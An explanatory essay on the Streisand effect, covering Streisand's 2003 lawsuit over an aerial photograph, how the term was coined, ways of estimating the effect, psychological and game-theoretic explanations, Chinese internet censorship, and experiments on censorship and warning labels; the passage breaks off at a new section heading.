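# The Streisand effect: when attempts to suppress information spread it further

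## The lawsuit, the name and what the term means

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress information spreads it further. Sending a legal threat, deleting a post or blocking a website can draw attention to the material, so that more people see it than if it had been left alone. The name comes from the singer and actress Barbra Streisand, who in 2003 sued a photographer over an aerial picture of her house in Malibu, California. Journalists now apply the term to almost any attempt at suppression that goes badly, from a celebrity's complaint about an unflattering photograph to a government's ban on a book. The worry that suppression will backfire also comes up over leaked software, dangerous laboratory findings and AI models that their developers hold back.

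How often attempts to suppress information backfire is much less clear than the phrase's popularity suggests, if only because a legal letter that works doesn't lead to a news story. Even the original case reaches most readers with conflicting dates, sums and counts.

### The suit over Image 3850

Kenneth Adelman, a retired software entrepreneur, and his wife Gabrielle started the California Coastal Records Project in 2002. They flew along the coast in their own helicopter, took a photograph about every 500 feet, and put more than 12,000 of the pictures on a public website, where scientists, officials and campaigners could use them to track changes in the shoreline. One frame, Image 3850, shows a stretch of Malibu bluff with Streisand's estate on top. In *Streisand sues photographer for posting pictures of Malibu estate* (2003), a news report from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the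 Press, Adelman said he had used a digital camera without a telephoto lens and that the estate filled only 3 percent of the frame.

A visitor to the site had captioned the picture "Streisand Estate, Malibu" using a feature that let the public label photographs, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Judge Orders Streisand to Pay $177,000 for Photographer's Legal Fees* (2004). The caption became a large part of the dispute because Streisand's side complained that Adelman had left thousands of other homeowners anonymous.

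Some accounts date the filing to February 2003 and others to May. Adelman's own account, which the weblog Boing Boing (2003) reproduced on 1 June, explains the discrepancy. In February he received a letter from Streisand's lawyer, John Gatti, demanding that he stop photographing, displaying and identifying her home. Adelman refused, and a second letter came. Streisand filed suit in Los Angeles Superior Court on 20 May against Adelman, his internet provider Layer42.net, and Pictopia.com, a firm that sold prints of the photographs. She filed the complaint under seal, but The Smoking Gun published it ten days later in *Barbra Sues Over Aerial Photos*. In the complaint, her lawyers argued that the pictures gave strangers a "road map into her residence".

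Reports also differ on how much she asked for. The political magazine CounterPunch (2003) put it at $50 million on 29 May, and that figure has remained in use. Other reports of the time gave $10 million, including those in the Los Angeles Times and the Southeast Missourian (*Photographer wants court to dismiss lawsuit*, 2003). RCFP listed five claims: three for invasion of privacy, one for misuse of her right of publicity and one under California's Anti-Paparazzi Act. Five claims at $10 million each would come to $50 million, which may explain both figures.

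Judge Allan Goodman dismissed the suit on 3 December 2003, in what RCFP's *Court throws out Streisand's invasion of privacy lawsuit* (2003) called a tentative 46-page ruling. He relied on California's anti-SLAPP ("strategic lawsuit against public participation") statute, which protects people from suits meant to silence them on public matters. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Online Posting of Image of Streisand Estate Upheld by Court* (2003) explained that Adelman first had to show that posting the pictures was an exercise of free speech on a public issue, here the protection of the coast. The burden then moved to Streisand to establish a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy, and a serious invasion of it. Goodman found that she was a public figure, that she had let other publications show her property before, and that aircraft passing over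 a back garden are an ordinary part of life. He also reasoned that people could find the caption only after reaching Adelman's site, so it had not drawn extra attention to the picture.

Streisand then contested the legal bill. Adelman's side sought $220,000, and in May 2004 Goodman set the award at $177,107.54 (The Smoking Gun, *Streisand Socked With $177,000 Legal Bill*).

It is still debatable what Streisand wanted removed. In a statement on her website, *Software Tycoon Uses Streisand's Name to Promote His Website* (2003), her side said that her representatives had first asked Adelman only to take her name off the picture, and that they went to court because he declined. Ladron De Guevara reported in *Streisand's invasion of privacy lawsuit washes up* that her lawyer complained after the ruling that the court had ignored the main issue, the name. In her memoir *My Name Is Barbra* (2023),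 Streisand wrote that she had never objected to the photograph itself. She said she had felt she was standing up for a principle, "but in retrospect, it was a mistake", and had assumed her lawyer asked only for her name to be removed.

The February letter conflicts with the claim that Streisand objected only to the use of her name, because Gatti also demanded that the photographing and display stop. Both accounts could still be true. Gatti may have gone further than his client wished, as the memoir implies, or a milder request may have come earlier. Adelman wrote that Streisand had been complaining since shortly after the site opened. She has since published detailed photographs of the property, which slightly supports her version, though by then she had little privacy left to protect there.

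The disagreement affects what to count as spreading the secret. If the secret was the photograph, we should count copies of it. But newspapers that described the house when reporting the suit also helped spread the secret if it was the link between Streisand's name and the house, whether or not they printed the photograph.

### How the effect got its name

Techdirt, a weblog about technology and law, described the effect before it had a name. Its post *Photo Of Streisand Home Becomes An Internet Hit*, published on 24 June 2003 while the case was still before the court, observed that anyone who tries to hide something from the internet is likely to make it more widely available. By then, people were downloading their own copies of the photograph.

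Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, coined the name eighteen months later in a post about Urinal.net, a site that published photographs of urinals. The Marco Beach Ocean Resort had objected to finding its name there, and the site's owners responded by distorting the name. The resort's lawyers had also claimed copyright in their own letter and told the recipients not to forward or copy it. In *Since When Is It Illegal To Just Mention A Trademark Online?*, published on Techdirt on 5 January 2005, Masnick wondered how long lawyers would take to see that trying to repress something "that most people would never, ever see" was likely to put it in front of many more. He suggested calling this "the Streisand Effect".

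Masnick makes two claims in his sentence, and people who use the phrase often confuse them. The first is that more people see the thing now than would have seen it otherwise. The second, expressed by the word "likely", is about how often this happens. A single good case can support the first claim, but the second needs a great many cases, including unremarkable ones. Masnick gave no figures even for urinal.net.

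The idea is older than the internet. In the *Annals*, Tacitus describes how Nero ordered the libellous writings of Fabricius Veiento burned in AD 62. Readers sought out the books while it was dangerous to get them, then forgot them once anyone could own them freely. Unlike the Californian case, the Roman one allows a comparison between interest during the ban and interest after it ended.

### What counts as a Streisand effect

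In the strict sense, a Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress something causes more people to see or obtain it than would have done so without the attempt. What would have happened without the attempt is called the counterfactual. Write N₁ for the number of people who obtain the material after someone tries to suppress it, and N₀ for the number who would have obtained it over the same period if nobody had tried. There is a Streisand effect when

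N₁ − N₀ > 0.

It may be possible to count N₁, but nobody can observe N₀, because the attempt did take place. Nearly all the difficulty in studying the effect comes from estimating N₀. N₁ can be very large without any effect if the material was about to spread anyway. There can also be an effect when the numbers are falling, if interest was already dying and the attempt at suppression slowed the decline.

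Who gets counted also matters. Some people only hear about the suppression, some look for the material, and some get it. For Image 3850, the differences between these groups were small because anyone who wanted the picture could open a public website. But a reader who hears of a banned book may never find a copy, and a person who downloads a technical file may be unable to use it. News reports tend to measure attention to the suppression, because that is the easiest of the three to see, and then treat it as a measure of circulation.

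Several other things can happen after an attempt at suppression, and everyday usage lumps them in with the Streisand effect:

- Censorship backfire is any unwanted result for the censor, such as protest or a lost reputation, whether or not the material spreads. Streisand's bill of $177,107.54 would have been a backfire even if nobody had ever looked at the photograph.
- The gateway effect occurs when people who learn to get round a new block also reach other material that the censor blocked long before. A user who installs a circumvention tool to get back to a photo-sharing app may go on to read a foreign newspaper that has been off limits for years. (China's block of Instagram is the best-known instance.)
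- Displacement occurs when the material or its users move to another host without necessarily growing in number, as when a forum closes on one site and the same few thousand members reopen it elsewhere.

A single event can produce more than one of these. An attempt at suppression can also backfire and still succeed, making the censor look ridiculous while fewer people get the material. A newspaper would probably report that as a Streisand effect, although it doesn't meet the strict definition.

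### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The cleanest way to estimate N₀ is an experiment in which a researcher randomly assigns people to two groups, tells only one group that some material is forbidden, and compares what the groups do. Researchers can't randomly assign lawsuits or national firewalls, so much of the evidence about real censorship comes from natural experiments, which use a real event in place of an experimenter's intervention. For example, if a government blocks a website overnight, researchers can compare what the site's users did in the days before and after.

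A before-and-after comparison works only to the extent that the timing of the event was unrelated to demand for the material, and often it wasn't. Censors tend to act when something has begun to spread. A video whose audience is doubling every day would probably have gained viewers the next day even without a removal order, but a simple before-and-after count includes all of those viewers in the order's effect.

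Difference-in-differences deals with part of this problem by adding a comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loans of a banned novel rise from 100 a month to 160 after the ban, while loans of a similar novel that nobody banned rise from 100 to 130. The before-and-after count gives 60 extra loans. But the other novel gained 30 over the same months, perhaps because the school term had started, so the estimate of what the ban did is

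(160 − 100) − (130 − 100) = 30.

The method assumes that the figures for the two novels would have kept moving in parallel without the ban. Researchers can only check whether they did so before the ban. They also have to assume that the ban didn't affect the comparison novel. If people who came in for the banned book took home both, the ban raised the comparison figure and the estimate is too low.

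### Six downloads and 420,000 visits

The figures usually quoted for the Streisand case compare downloads of the photograph before the suit with visits to the whole site afterwards. According to Goodman's ruling, Image 3850 was downloaded six times before the suit, twice to the internet address of Streisand's lawyers, and there were two orders for prints, one from her lawyers and one from a neighbour. The usual source for the later figure is the *San Jose Mercury News*, which reported in June 2003 that more than 420,000 people had visited the site over the month. Some retellings misreport those visits as downloads of the photograph. In *"The Streisand Effect" background & history*, a page on a fan site that takes Streisand's side, Matt Howe writes that Adelman told the press of more than half a million visits.

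The ratio of 420,000 to six, or 70,000 to one, means very little because it compares visits to a website with more than 12,000 pictures to downloads of a single picture. The popular version of the story doesn't include the site's ordinary monthly traffic before the suit or the number of downloads of Image 3850 afterwards, so it can't show how much either visits or downloads rose.

The site had other publicity in these months. Boing Boing had written about the project before the lawsuit, and the Center for Land Use Interpretation exhibited the photographs and gave visitors access to the website. Some growth would therefore have come without Streisand. A difference-in-differences analysis might separate that growth from the growth caused by the lawsuit. A similar archive whose owner nobody sued would be a better comparison group than the most obvious one, the other photographs on Adelman's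 site, because people who came to see Streisand's house could easily look at her neighbours' houses too.

Still, it is hard to doubt that the lawsuit spread the picture. An exhibition open three afternoons a week would not bring hundreds of thousands of people to a website in a month, and the Los Angeles Times placed the site's jump in popularity after the suit had drawn press attention from around the world. Goodman's remark about the caption also suggests that few people would otherwise have found the picture, since hardly anyone would have come across the label by accident. Some of the evidence does not depend on traffic counts. Boing Boing thanked a reader for supplying the picture and asked whether anyone with a private plane would like to take another. The Smoking Gun published a cropped version, then mocked the complaint by adding the county assessor's map and a satellite image of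 the property with a red arrow pointing to the house. Both sites were responding directly to the suit and would have had no reason to publish this material without it. There was therefore a Streisand effect in the strict sense, though the published figures do not establish its size.

Gatti's two private letters in 2003 were already attempts to suppress the photograph, but three months after the first, it had been downloaded only six times. The crowd came when the press reported the lawsuit. Whatever their reasons for looking, these visitors first had to hear that the photograph existed, and only Adelman had received the letters.

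## Why suppression might raise demand

News of the lawsuit explains how people learned that Image 3850 existed, but not why they wanted to see it, since an aerial photograph of a house is not very interesting. Three common explanations are that people may resent losing access to something, that they may take the suppression as a sign that the material is worth seeing, and that they may enjoy the story of the suppression and come across the material while following it. All three could be true of the same case, but they lead to different predictions about when suppression will fail.

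### Resentment, inference and news

The psychologist Jack Brehm published the theory behind the first explanation in 1966. According to *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory*, Brehm held that people whose freedom to do something is threatened or eliminated experience psychological reactance, a motive to get that freedom back. The forbidden act also becomes more attractive to them, especially if the freedom matters to them. If a council withdraws a novel from the town library, someone who has borrowed novels there for years should want that one more than she did before.

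The theory applies only to people who already believed they had the freedom. It therefore predicts a stronger response to a sudden ban on something popular than to one in force since before the reader was born. A person in another country whose access hasn't changed has little reason to react.

Reactance can also turn people against whoever imposed the restriction, or against the alternative they have to accept, without increasing demand for the forbidden thing. Mazis (1975) compared people who had to give up their preferred detergent for a no-phosphate product with people who could keep their brand. Reactance mostly lowered the switchers' opinion of no-phosphate detergents and did little to raise their opinion of their old brand. If censorship works the same way, a ban could make readers despise the censor and the approved newspapers without sending many of them in search of the banned one.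 The ban would have backfired, but without causing a Streisand effect. People may even talk themselves out of wanting what they can't have.

The second explanation is that people guess from the suppression itself that a document contains something damaging, so they may want to read it even if they don't resent the suppression. The guess is reasonable, because someone who knows what the document contains has gone to some trouble to stop others reading it. How reasonable it is depends on who did the suppressing and how selectively. A minister who asks a newspaper to drop one particular story reveals a lot about that story, but a company whose software sends out thousands of removal demands a day reveals almost nothing about the material any one of them targets. Demand of this kind should also collapse once a few people have seen the material and reported that it's dull.

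The third explanation is that attempts at suppression are themselves news. *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists as one cause of the effect that people find censorship interesting regardless of what is being hidden. When Beyoncé's publicist asked BuzzFeed to remove unflattering photographs of her, BuzzFeed published a second article about the request. The Swaddle's *The Streisand Effect Proves When You Try to Hide Something* reports that edited versions of one picture then appeared on message boards and social media, showing Beyoncé as a weightlifter and as the Incredible Hulk, and that Google searches for the picture jumped.

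A maker of the documentary *Tickled* tells a similar story in Webworm's *20 Years of The Streisand Effect*. A man named D'Amato, who objected to the film, came to a screening, took the microphone and issued legal threats, and shortly afterwards he sued. The dispute got the film-makers a spot on ABC's *Nightline*, and HBO commissioned a short sequel. The quarrel was a good story by itself, so *Nightline* viewers didn't have to resent or infer anything to be interested. It is unclear how much the dispute added to the film's audience, since the film had already played at Sundance and would have found some viewers anyway.

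All three explanations require people to know that someone has tried to suppress something. For reactance, they must also feel that the attempt restricts them personally. To draw an inference, they must know roughly who made the attempt and believe that the suppressor knew what was in the material. For news coverage to work, they need only come across the story. Coverage can also reach people who had never heard of the material, whereas reactance and inference make people keener to see it once they have heard of it. A censor who keeps the attempt secret avoids all three effects, and Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, list hiding the existence of censorship among the tactics that censors use to reduce outrage.

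The explanations are hard to tell apart after the fact. Nero ordered Veiento's books burned, and readers forgot them once anyone could own them freely. Reactance predicts this, because the readers had their freedom back. Inference seems to predict continued interest, since Nero's wish to burn the books was still good evidence that they contained something damaging. But by then curious readers had also had time to find copies and be disappointed, so Tacitus's brief account fits either explanation.

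### A game between a Star and her audience

Jeanne Hagenbach and Frédéric Koessler turned the second explanation into a mathematical model. Hagenbach and Koessler (2017), in *The Streisand effect*, use a signalling game, in which one player knows something that the others try to work out from what that player does. The players are a Star and a group of Receivers, and the game runs as follows:

1. A picture of the Star gets out. Its release is a given, and no player chooses it.
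2. The Star knows whether the picture is embarrassing or neutral. The Receivers don't.
3. The Star decides whether to censor the picture. She wants it to go unseen.
4. The Receivers observe her decision and choose how much effort to put into finding the picture. The more embarrassing they expect it to be, the harder they look.

In this game, censorship makes the picture harder to find for any given amount of effort, but it can also lead the Receivers to make more effort. Whether the Star should censor depends on which effect is larger.

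Some invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose the Receivers find a picture with a chance of 0.05 if they believe it's neutral and 0.60 if they believe it's embarrassing, and that censorship halves whichever chance applies. Suppose also that owners of neutral pictures don't bother to censor them. Any act of censorship then reveals an embarrassing picture, and the Receivers find it with a chance of

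0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30.

If the Star had left the picture alone and the Receivers had assumed it was neutral, the chance of discovery would have been 0.05. A rational Star therefore leaves the picture alone, even though censoring it would have halved the chance of discovery if nobody had drawn any conclusion from the censorship.

More generally, write p_N for the chance that the Receivers find an uncensored picture they believe to be neutral, p_E for the chance if they believe it to be embarrassing, and k for the fraction of the chance that survives censorship. An act of censorship that gives the secret away is worth it only if

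k × p_E < p_N.

With the numbers above, k would have to be below one-twelfth, so censorship would have to remove more than about 92 percent of the chance of discovery. Censorship could also help the Star if people were likely to see the picture anyway. If p_N were 0.40, censoring an embarrassing picture would benefit the Star by lowering the chance of discovery from 0.40 to 0.30. This agrees with Hagenbach and Koessler's result that, with fully rational players, censorship cannot occur when the Receivers have little chance of finding a picture they believe to be neutral.

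If all owners leave their pictures alone, an untouched picture could be of either kind, so the Receivers can't assume that it's neutral. Suppose one picture in ten is embarrassing, and that the chance of discovery rises in a straight line with the Receivers' suspicion. An untouched picture then has a 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.105 chance of discovery, which is still much better for the Star than the 0.30 chance with censorship. With these numbers, censorship would help the Star only if the Receivers already thought it more than about 45 percent likely that the picture was embarrassing, because a Star who is already suspected has less to lose by confirming the suspicion.

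In the model so far, a Star who understands her audience never causes a Streisand effect. To produce one, Hagenbach and Koessler drop the assumption that everyone fully understands the signal, using a method that the economist Philippe Jehiel introduced in 2005. Jehiel (2026) explains in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* that people in complex settings can't gather enough evidence to learn how others behave in every situation. Instead, they group situations together, learn the average behaviour in each group, and act as if that average held in every situation in the group. The average is accurate, with common situations counting for more than rare ones, but people are wrong to apply it to each situation.

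Suppose the Receivers know how often Stars censor pictures but have never noticed that Stars mostly censor the embarrassing ones. They then learn nothing from an act of censorship and stay at their original suspicion of one in ten. The Star benefits from censoring because it cuts the chance of discovery from 0.105 to about 0.05. Hagenbach and Koessler find more generally that partially sophisticated Receivers respond less to what the Star does, which makes censorship more likely.

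The more interesting case is the one where the Star is the person who misunderstands. Suppose she knows only how hard people search on average, over censored and uncensored pictures together. In the example, a tenth of pictures are embarrassing and their owners censor them, and the rest are neutral and their owners leave them alone. If we measure searching by the chance of success before censorship halves it, the average is

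0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105.

The Star assumes that people will search this hard whatever she does, so she expects censorship to lower the chance that the picture is found from 0.105 to about 0.05. But the Receivers fully understand what censorship means. They search as hard as they would for any embarrassing picture and find it with a chance of 0.30, six times the 0.05 she would have faced by doing nothing. Hagenbach and Koessler show that, in equilibrium, a partially sophisticated Star may censor a picture even though this makes it more likely to be found, because she doesn't expect the interest that censoring it creates. More statistics of the same kind won't correct her, because her average is already right.

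In this model, a Streisand effect comes from a misjudgment by the censor. This fits the usual telling of the Streisand story, in which a rich person's lawyers fail to foresee an obvious result, but two of the model's simplifications are reasons for caution. The Star in the game wants only to keep the picture unseen, while real people also sue to deter the next photographer or, as Streisand said of herself, to stand up for a principle. A person with those aims might knowingly accept a larger audience, which wouldn't be a mistake. The model also assumes that the Receivers see what the Star does, and so leaves out the role of reporters, who in 2003 had to tell the public what Streisand had done.

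### Why small costs may be enough

In *Censored*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2018) argues that few people in China bother to get round the Great Firewall, the system that the government uses to block foreign websites, even though the software for doing so is fairly easy to find. If suppression raised demand as much as the Streisand story suggests, large numbers of people should be using that software. Roberts also argues that an imperfect barrier serves the government better than a perfect one would. She compares censorship to a tax, because people can still get the information, but getting it takes more time, money and trouble.

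Roberts divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means announcing rules and punishing people who break them. Friction means making information slower, more expensive or less convenient to reach, without necessarily forbidding it. Flooding means putting out so much distracting material that people pay attention to something else.

Roberts accepts that fear can backfire. Censorship that relies on fear is visible because the government has to tell people the rules it wants them to obey, and her experiments found more anger and curiosity than fear among people who ran into it. She says the Chinese government mostly reserves intimidation for journalists, activists, entertainers and others with a wide audience, and uses friction and flooding on everyone else. She told Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that these methods redirect internet users without making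 the censorship obvious to them. Reactance, inference and news coverage all depend on people knowing about the censorship, and these methods take that knowledge away.

Friction works because people have far more to read than they have time for. Roberts calls them "rationally ignorant" because they take in only what seems worth the trouble. Demand for most information is therefore elastic, meaning that it falls a lot when the information becomes slightly harder to get. If a page won't load, the reader opens another one. Friction works less well during a sudden crisis, when people may need the news badly enough to put in the extra effort. Flooding can still help the government at such times, because it makes other information easier to get and doesn't draw attention to what the government wants to hide.

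*Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, Roberts's (2014) doctoral dissertation, describes what happened after Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010. The government blocked Google's unfiltered Hong Kong site and let through only about a quarter of requests to Gmail and the social network Google Plus. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3 percent in 2013. Most of the young former Gmail users whom Roberts interviewed that summer had moved to Chinese services, and many didn't know that the government was behind the slow connection. A minority knew and kept using Google in defiance.

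Those interviews are a small, informal sample, but they suggest how reactance and friction can coexist. Some people who recognised the restriction resisted it, while those who mistook it for a bad connection left. The fall in Google's market share is weaker evidence because we can't attribute all of it to slow loading. A large Chinese telephone company also removed Google search from its platform, and some observers thought Google was already losing to its Chinese rival Baidu.

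Roberts also studied weekends, when fewer of China's censors work and sensitive posts stay up longer. She compared online discussion of 120 self-immolations between 2011 and 2013, mostly protests in Tibet, and found that it lasted longer when the event fell on a weekend. Protesters are unlikely to have chosen the day to suit the censors' schedule, so this is a reasonable natural experiment. However, some of the extra discussion may have come from people having more free time at weekends.

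Her 2015 survey of urban residents in China gives the clearest picture of how few people make the effort to get round the Firewall. Only 60 percent of those surveyed had ever used the internet, and 52 percent of these users, or about 31 percent of the whole sample, knew that the Firewall existed and could be evaded. Only 5 percent of the sample had ever got round it, about one in six of those who knew they could. The rest of those who knew mostly said that it was inconvenient, that they didn't know how, or that they had no reason to, and few mentioned fear.

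The survey shows that knowing about censorship isn't enough to make most people act. But some of that 5 percent may have become interested in foreign websites only after the government blocked them, so the survey doesn't rule out that the Firewall increased demand. Its questions were also about censorship in general. Someone who doesn't care that thousands of websites are blocked might still look for one photograph that everyone is talking about, especially if it takes only seconds to find.

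### Awareness, search and success

Roberts's account and the three explanations for extra demand concern different stages of the same process, and a simple identity helps to keep the stages apart:

people reached = people aware × share who look × share of those who find a copy.

Here "people aware" means people who know that the material exists. The identity is true by definition, so it explains nothing on its own, but it helps show which quantities a piece of evidence covers and which it leaves out. News coverage raises the number of people aware. Reactance and inference raise the share who look. Friction lowers the share who find a copy. It also lowers the share who look, because people who expect a long search often don't start one. Flooding has much the same effect because it gives people something easier to read. Fear could raise or lower the total, since a public threat makes some people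 cautious but alerts others that there is something to find.

Suppose 10,000 people know about an obscure document, 1 percent of them look for it, and all of those find it. Someone then tries to suppress it, the press reports the attempt, and a million people hear of the document, of whom 5 percent go looking. The outcome depends on how hard it has become to get a copy:

| | People aware | Share who look | Share of those who find a copy | People reached |
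|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to suppress it | 10,000 | 1% | All | 100 |
| Publicised suppression, copies scarce | 1,000,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| Publicised suppression, copies common | 1,000,000 | 5% | 1 in 2 | 25,000 |

In both cases of suppression, the number of people looking for the document rises from 100 to 50,000. Judged by press coverage or searches, both attempts would seem to have failed equally badly. But where copies are scarce, suppression halves the number of people who get the document, from 100 to 50. If one in 500 searches succeeded, 100 people would get it, the same number as without suppression.

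Image 3850, which anyone could open on a public website, was close to the bottom row. A printed book is closer to the middle row after the police have seized most of the stock, at least until someone scans a copy.

The three factors affect one another, so an example that changes one and holds the others fixed can mislead. A person who finds a copy may post it, which makes it easier for the next person to find, and a share that starts at one in a thousand may rise. Competition can work in the other direction. *The dark side of transparency* (Mayskaya and Nikandrova, 2023) models a person with a possibly compromising story and several seekers who each want to be the first to report it. With more seekers, the story comes out at a faster rate, but each seeker is discouraged because a rival may report it first. This discouragement applies more to reporters chasing a scoop than to ordinary readers,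 who lose nothing if somebody else has already seen the picture.

The identity also fits some cases awkwardly. When a newspaper prints the disputed photograph next to its report of the lawsuit, readers see it without looking for it. We can count them as people who looked and succeeded, but seeing the photograph took no effort and didn't require resentment or curiosity.

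## Controlled experiments on forbidden material

Researchers have run experiments on forbidden material since the early 1970s. They usually find that forbidding something makes people say they want it more, but very few have checked whether people go looking for it.

### Students who lost a promised tape

Ashmore, Ramchandra and Jones presented one of the first of these studies at a conference in New York in 1971. According to Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, participants learned that the dean had censored a speech they were due to hear in defense of a certain position. A control group only gave its opinion of the position. Those denied the speech moved towards its position, whether or not they had agreed with it before. Ashmore and colleagues attributed this to reactance, arguing that the dean had threatened the participants' freedom to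 hold the opinion.

Another possible explanation is balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider set out in 1958. It holds that people like to agree with those they like and disagree with those they dislike. Censoring a speech shows that the censor opposes it, so if the participants disliked the dean, they could have shifted towards the speech's position just to disagree with him.

In 1973, Worchel and Arnold tested whether the effect of censorship depends on who the censor is. Participants expected a speech on an issue they had no strong view about, then heard that either a group they liked or one they disliked had censored it. In both cases they wanted the speech more and agreed with it more, as reactance theory predicts. Balance theory predicts this effect only for the disliked censor.

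In some versions, though, the experimenter said he would ignore the censor and play the speech anyway, and the effect then depended on who had objected. Compared with people who had heard nothing about censorship, participants were more eager to hear the speech and agreed with it more if the disliked group had tried to stop it, but were less eager and agreed less if the liked group had.

Many online cases look more like this failed attempt than like a successful ban. Streisand's suit never took Image 3850 off Adelman's website, so people who read about the suit could still see the image. If the result carries over, their opinion of Streisand should have strongly influenced whether they went to look, though a single experiment about a single issue is weak support for that conclusion.

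The 1975 study was larger and varied more factors. Worchel and colleagues recruited 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina and tested them in groups of three to five. The students expected to hear a tape arguing either that police should never be allowed on university campuses, which they mostly disagreed with, or that mixed dormitories were good for university life, which they mostly agreed with. The experimenter then told them that an outside group had reviewed the study and didn't want the tape played. This censor was either the YM-YWCA, a Christian association the students liked, or the John Birch Society, a far-right organisation they disliked. To make the censor seem expert, the experimenter also told some students that it had just completed a two-year study of the issue and wanted the tape held back until it had analysed the results. Control students heard nothing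 about censorship and expected the tape to play.

All the students rated their desire to hear the tape from 1 (very much) to 21 (very little), so lower numbers mean stronger desire. Control students waiting for the dormitory tape averaged 10.46, while students whose tape was censored averaged between 4.88 and 5.86, depending on the censor. Averages for the police tape were similar, between 4.81 and 5.43, in three of its four censorship conditions. In the fourth, where students liked the censor and the censor seemed expert, the average was 13.86, a significantly weaker desire than in the control group. Censorship therefore weakened the desire to hear a tape only when students already disagreed with its message, liked the censor and thought the censor knew the subject.

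Opinions followed much the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (agree) to 21 (disagree), control students averaged 16.44 on keeping police off campus. In the three conditions where censorship raised demand, the averages fell to between 10.95 and 12.42, close to neutral. When the censor was a liked expert, the average was 17.52, not significantly different from the control group's. On mixed dormitories, where students already leaned toward agreement and so had less room to shift, the average fell from 7.21 to about 5. A second experimenter, who didn't know which condition each group was in, collected these opinions in what looked like an unrelated survey. This makes it less likely that students were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The first experimenter collected the desire ratings, so they lacked this safeguard.

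Censoring the tape also made students like the YM-YWCA less, except where it had seemed expert on the police question. Its rating was 4.21, compared with 3.27 in the control group, on a ten-point scale where higher numbers mean more dislike. The John Birch Society's rating didn't change, perhaps because students already disliked it so much.

Worchel and colleagues also doubted that censors gain anything by explaining themselves, because students in the one condition where censorship worked judged the YM-YWCA's reason no better than the other students did. This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because the researchers didn't compare a good reason with a bad one from the same censor.

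The five-point drop in desire was very large, about three times the standard deviation of the groups' average ratings. But each condition had only six small groups, so the evidence for the size of the effect is weak, and the evidence for the single exception is weaker. The direction of the effect is better supported because it appeared in all three studies, although Worchel and Arnold worked on two of them.

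The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of censorship, because the control students still expected to hear the tape while the others had lost it. People may want something more simply because they can't have it, even if nobody has censored it. Adding a group that lost the tape because the player had broken would have shown how much of the extra desire came from the censorship. The experimenters also gave nobody a way to get the tape, so students could claim to want it badly without having to act on it.

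### Warning labels and forbidden fruit

A warning label suggests that people should avoid the material but leaves it available. Psychologists have two competing hypotheses about how these labels affect viewers. One is the tainted fruit effect, in which the label puts viewers off a film by making it look harmful. The other is the forbidden fruit effect, in which viewers feel that someone is trying to control what they watch and want to see the film more as a result.

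Brad Bushman and Angela Stack compared the two in 1996, in three experiments on violent television films. Wren summarises the results in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*. In the first, warning labels increased interest in the films, especially when the warning came from an authority, the US Surgeon General. In the second, the labels especially attracted people who scored high on a questionnaire about resisting control, which asked, for example, whether they tended to defy instructions. The third compared a label that only said the film contained some violence with one that also advised viewer discretion. The label with the advice attracted more interest, which fits reactance better than inference, since both labels mentioned the violence.

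The Surgeon General result may be compatible with the 1975 study, even though a respected expert was the only censor who succeeded there. The expert succeeded only with a message the students already disliked. When the same expert withheld the dormitory tape, which the students agreed with, they wanted it more. An expert's disapproval may be enough to put people off something they had doubts about, but not something they already wanted.

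Other experiments have given mixed results. *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) lists nine from 1980 to 2008. Five found a forbidden fruit effect. One found it in boys but not in girls, another found it for only one of the rating systems it tested, and two didn't find it at all. The closest to a real ban was a 1992 experiment by Simmons, who gave 65 college students in Britain a list of nine rock albums. Students who read that one of them was the only album declared legally obscene in the country ranked it as more attractive than a control group did.

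Bushman and Cantor pooled the earlier studies in a 2003 meta-analysis and found, according to Gosselt and colleagues, that the effect of labels depended on age and sex. Labels put off children under eight, attracted older children and teenagers, and stopped attracting people after about age 22. The average effect size was 0.25 for males, which is modest by the usual conventions, and 0.003 for females, which is close to zero.

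Gosselt and colleagues suspected that even these averages partly reflected the test materials. Most researchers had described each film or game in a paragraph or less and made the label hard to miss, for instance by printing it in capitals between asterisks. Real packaging has a large, colourful cover and a small symbol in the corner. In the only earlier study in their list that used real covers, Christenson tested "Parental Advisory" labels on music albums with 145 children aged 11 to 15 in 1992 and found that the labels made the albums less attractive.

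Gosselt and colleagues ran an experiment with the covers of real DVDs and video games. They first had pupils look at 50 covers and chose ones that were fairly unfamiliar and could plausibly carry a range of age ratings. Each of 657 Dutch pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, then saw ten covers at actual size on a laptop. Four were fillers without symbols. On the other six, the researchers varied the age rating and whether the cover carried warnings about violence, sex and bad language. The symbols didn't make the products more attractive to either age group.

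Presentation therefore seems to matter a lot. A prominent warning on a film described in little detail can raise interest, at least among young men, but the effect disappeared in both experiments that used realistic covers. Dutch children see these symbols on every DVD and game they pick up, so a rating of 16 doesn't make any one title stand out. The Dutch result is a better guide to routine restrictions than to a one-off ban reported in the newspapers, which may be the first thing a person hears about the material.

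### From stated interest to behaviour

The measures so far are all ratings or rankings. Lily FitzGibbon and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour in an experiment that they first circulated in 2020 and published in 2024. Millisecond, a company that sells software for psychology experiments, describes the experiment on its *Forbidden Fruit Task* page as a card-selection game with players aged 5 to 79. Restricting an option made players more curious about it. Borchert (2024) writes in the manual for Millisecond's version that the task measures people's tendency to seek out previously forbidden information.

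The cards in the game are arbitrary, so a player has little reason to think that a forbidden one hides anything important, and no scandal or news coverage draws attention to it. This suggests that restriction can create some curiosity by itself. But choosing a card takes almost no effort, and someone who would turn over a forbidden one may not spend an evening looking for a banned book.

### Free access in Beijing

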